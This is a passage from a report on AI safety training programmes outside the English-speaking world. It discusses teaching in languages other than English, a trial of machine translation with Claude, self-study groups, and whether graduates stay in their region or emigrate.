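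The Nepalese organisers hope that their participants will go on to SPAR or MATS. If they do, the course would help them hear about the field and learn the basics, but they would then face the same competition, visa requirements and applications in English as everyone else.

### English and other languages

Most of these programmes changed where people could train without changing the language:

| Programme | Language | Cost | Funder | Known position in 2026 |
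|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | English; the first camp was for French speakers | About €1,500 per participant | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Running |
| Global AI Safety Fellowship | Not stated | Up to $5,000 a month in pay per fellow | Not stated | No published results |
| LATAM Research Fellowship | Mainly English | Not stated | Not stated | No reported cohort |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | English, judging by its materials and mentors | About $20,500 per fellow | Cooperative AI Foundation and others | One cohort finished in April |
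| AI Safety Nepal | Not stated | $11,027 for the whole programme | Donations | Seeking money |

While EffiSciences was opening its bootcamp to people from abroad, it also held one-day introductions with slides and recordings in French. Three of these days reached 45 students, and Dana and colleagues put the cost at about €100 for food. They considered the days a good way to find people for the bootcamp. It makes sense to introduce the subject in French, because people who are still deciding whether AI safety interests them should not have to follow the argument in a second language. Those who go on to a research project will need English for most of the papers.

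Besides Concordia's translations in China, there may be many courses in Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or Portuguese that never appear in English-language directories or on the forums where AI safety programmes usually advertise. Counts based on those sources would miss them.

Teaching in a language other than English also requires instructors who know both the subject and the language. ML4Good can send the same instructor to France, Singapore and South Africa because all the camps are in English. Teaching in the local language would require a new team for almost every camp. The participants in Singapore also came from seven places and had no obvious common language besides English.

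### What machine translation can do

Translating reading material is much easier than finding teachers. In 2025 a forum user had Claude Sonnet 4 translate a long, technical essay on AI from English into 17 languages, including Mandarin, Arabic, Spanish and Latvian. The model read the whole essay first and wrote a summary and a glossary. It then translated one chapter at a time, using both throughout to keep terms consistent. The trial cost about $45, or less than $3 per language.

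The user, who is fluent in Dutch, found that version readable but clunky. Friends who read the Polish, French and Greek versions found them mostly accurate but unnatural. The Greek reader said that idioms were translated word for word. Reviews of all 17 translations by GPT-4o, another language model, always included criticisms but usually rated the translation as mostly fine. The user suspected that these reviews were too lenient. No fluent speaker seems to have checked the other 13 languages.

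Translating the word "alignment" was a particular problem. In Polish, Claude chose *wyrównanie*, which means levelling or evening out. Polish effective altruists had already debated the translation and settled on *dostosowywanie*, which means making something suitable for a purpose. Polish Wikipedia used a word for compliance or consistency, and a government document used one for bringing up a child. Someone who came across all four terms might not realise they referred to the same field.

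Some translations also stopped before the end of a chapter, because the user had limited the output length in tokens and models split some languages into many more tokens than others. The first chapter took 1,051 tokens in English, 1,464 in Spanish and 3,309 in Greek. A higher limit would solve this, but somebody has to notice that the ending is missing.

In a separate discussion of why nobody had translated all the main alignment texts, one commenter suggested translating an article into Dutch and back, twice, to see which details disappeared. This test needs no Dutch speaker, but it may make the translation look better than it is, because the model translating it may have been trained on the English original. Another commenter preferred to give the text to people who speak no English and do not know it is a translation, since they cannot guess what the English must have said. Course organisers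 could also ask readers of each version the same questions and compare their answers.

Translation by language models has probably improved since then, and a glossary agreed by researchers who speak the language would prevent many of the remaining errors. Translating a text costs only a few dollars, so organisers have little reason not to translate introductory reading. Subtle arguments need more careful translation, because a researcher who misses a qualification may design the wrong experiment.

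EffiSciences set up four self-study groups of five people in late 2022, mostly for students who had attended its bootcamp. The groups had good reading material but no weekly plan and no mentor who checked on them. They could ask for help but never did. Those that met remotely had trouble arranging meetings and soon stopped, and some members gave up for lack of time or motivation. Dana and colleagues concluded that such groups need set tasks and a mentor's help at least every three weeks.

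Translation software might also help with mentoring, if it let a mentor and a fellow each write in their own language. But it would not add mentors or give the fellow a job at the end.

### Whether graduates stay or leave

EffiSciences ran into the shortage of jobs even in France, which has strong universities and many AI researchers. It taught an accredited course at three leading institutions, and 40 students attended. Only five of them planned further training in AI safety, and two agreed to teach the course the next year. Dana and colleagues attributed the low number partly to a lack of AI safety internships in France, where many of the best students wanted to stay. EffiSciences therefore planned to offer internships itself and considered starting a laboratory in Paris.

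Some ML4Good alumni have found work at the European Commission or at CeSIA and SaferAI, two French organisations. Others have gone to MATS or the British government's AI institute. ML4Good does not say how many went to each, so outsiders cannot tell whether more of them stayed or left. None of the other four programmes appears to have published where its participants live now.

People who stay in their region can sometimes train others there. Participants in the first French camp started a group in Lausanne, which ran its own ML4Good bootcamp in February 2023 and planned another for that September. According to *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection Aalto EA Finland*, a student who could not attend MLAB because of visa problems organised a similar bootcamp in Finland. The student would have been better off at MLAB in Berkeley, but other people in Finland got training they would not otherwise have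 had.

People who move abroad after a programme may do better research, because they have experienced colleagues and a salary. But they add less to the world's supply of alignment researchers if they take jobs that others would have filled. Suppose a programme trains ten people in a country with no AI safety employers, and eight of them find jobs in London or Berkeley. If employers there can supervise only a fixed number of juniors, most of the eight take places that would have gone to somebody else. The field may then gain the equivalent of one or two researchers, because the eight are slightly better than the people who would otherwise have been hired. If all ten stay and three persuade local universities to employ them on alignment, the field gains three researchers, even though the other seven go back to different work.

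If employers abroad have room for more researchers, the answer changes, because the field gains eight researchers from emigration and only three if everyone stays. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 mostly lacked people to supervise juniors, so the case in which they have no room is more realistic for now. But the example also assumes three local jobs. In a country where no university or company wants such a researcher, people who stay will mostly have to work alone or leave the field, and emigration is then the better option.

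Hyams's plan for Cape Town tried to provide for both. AI Safety South Africa had already helped people who went on to MATS and to a job at BlueDot. The organisers hoped to connect fellows with a new AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town, and pointed to growing demand for researchers like them at three South African universities. They have not said whether any of the ten fellows took a post there.

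Emigrants can also contribute from abroad. An established researcher in California, for example, can supervise a student in Bangalore by video. Axiom Futures had a research manager who had graduated from an Indian Institute of Technology in 2022 and also worked as an engineer at FAR.AI. Remote supervision gives local students a supervisor without a senior researcher having to move back, although the students will still need an employer when the project ends.
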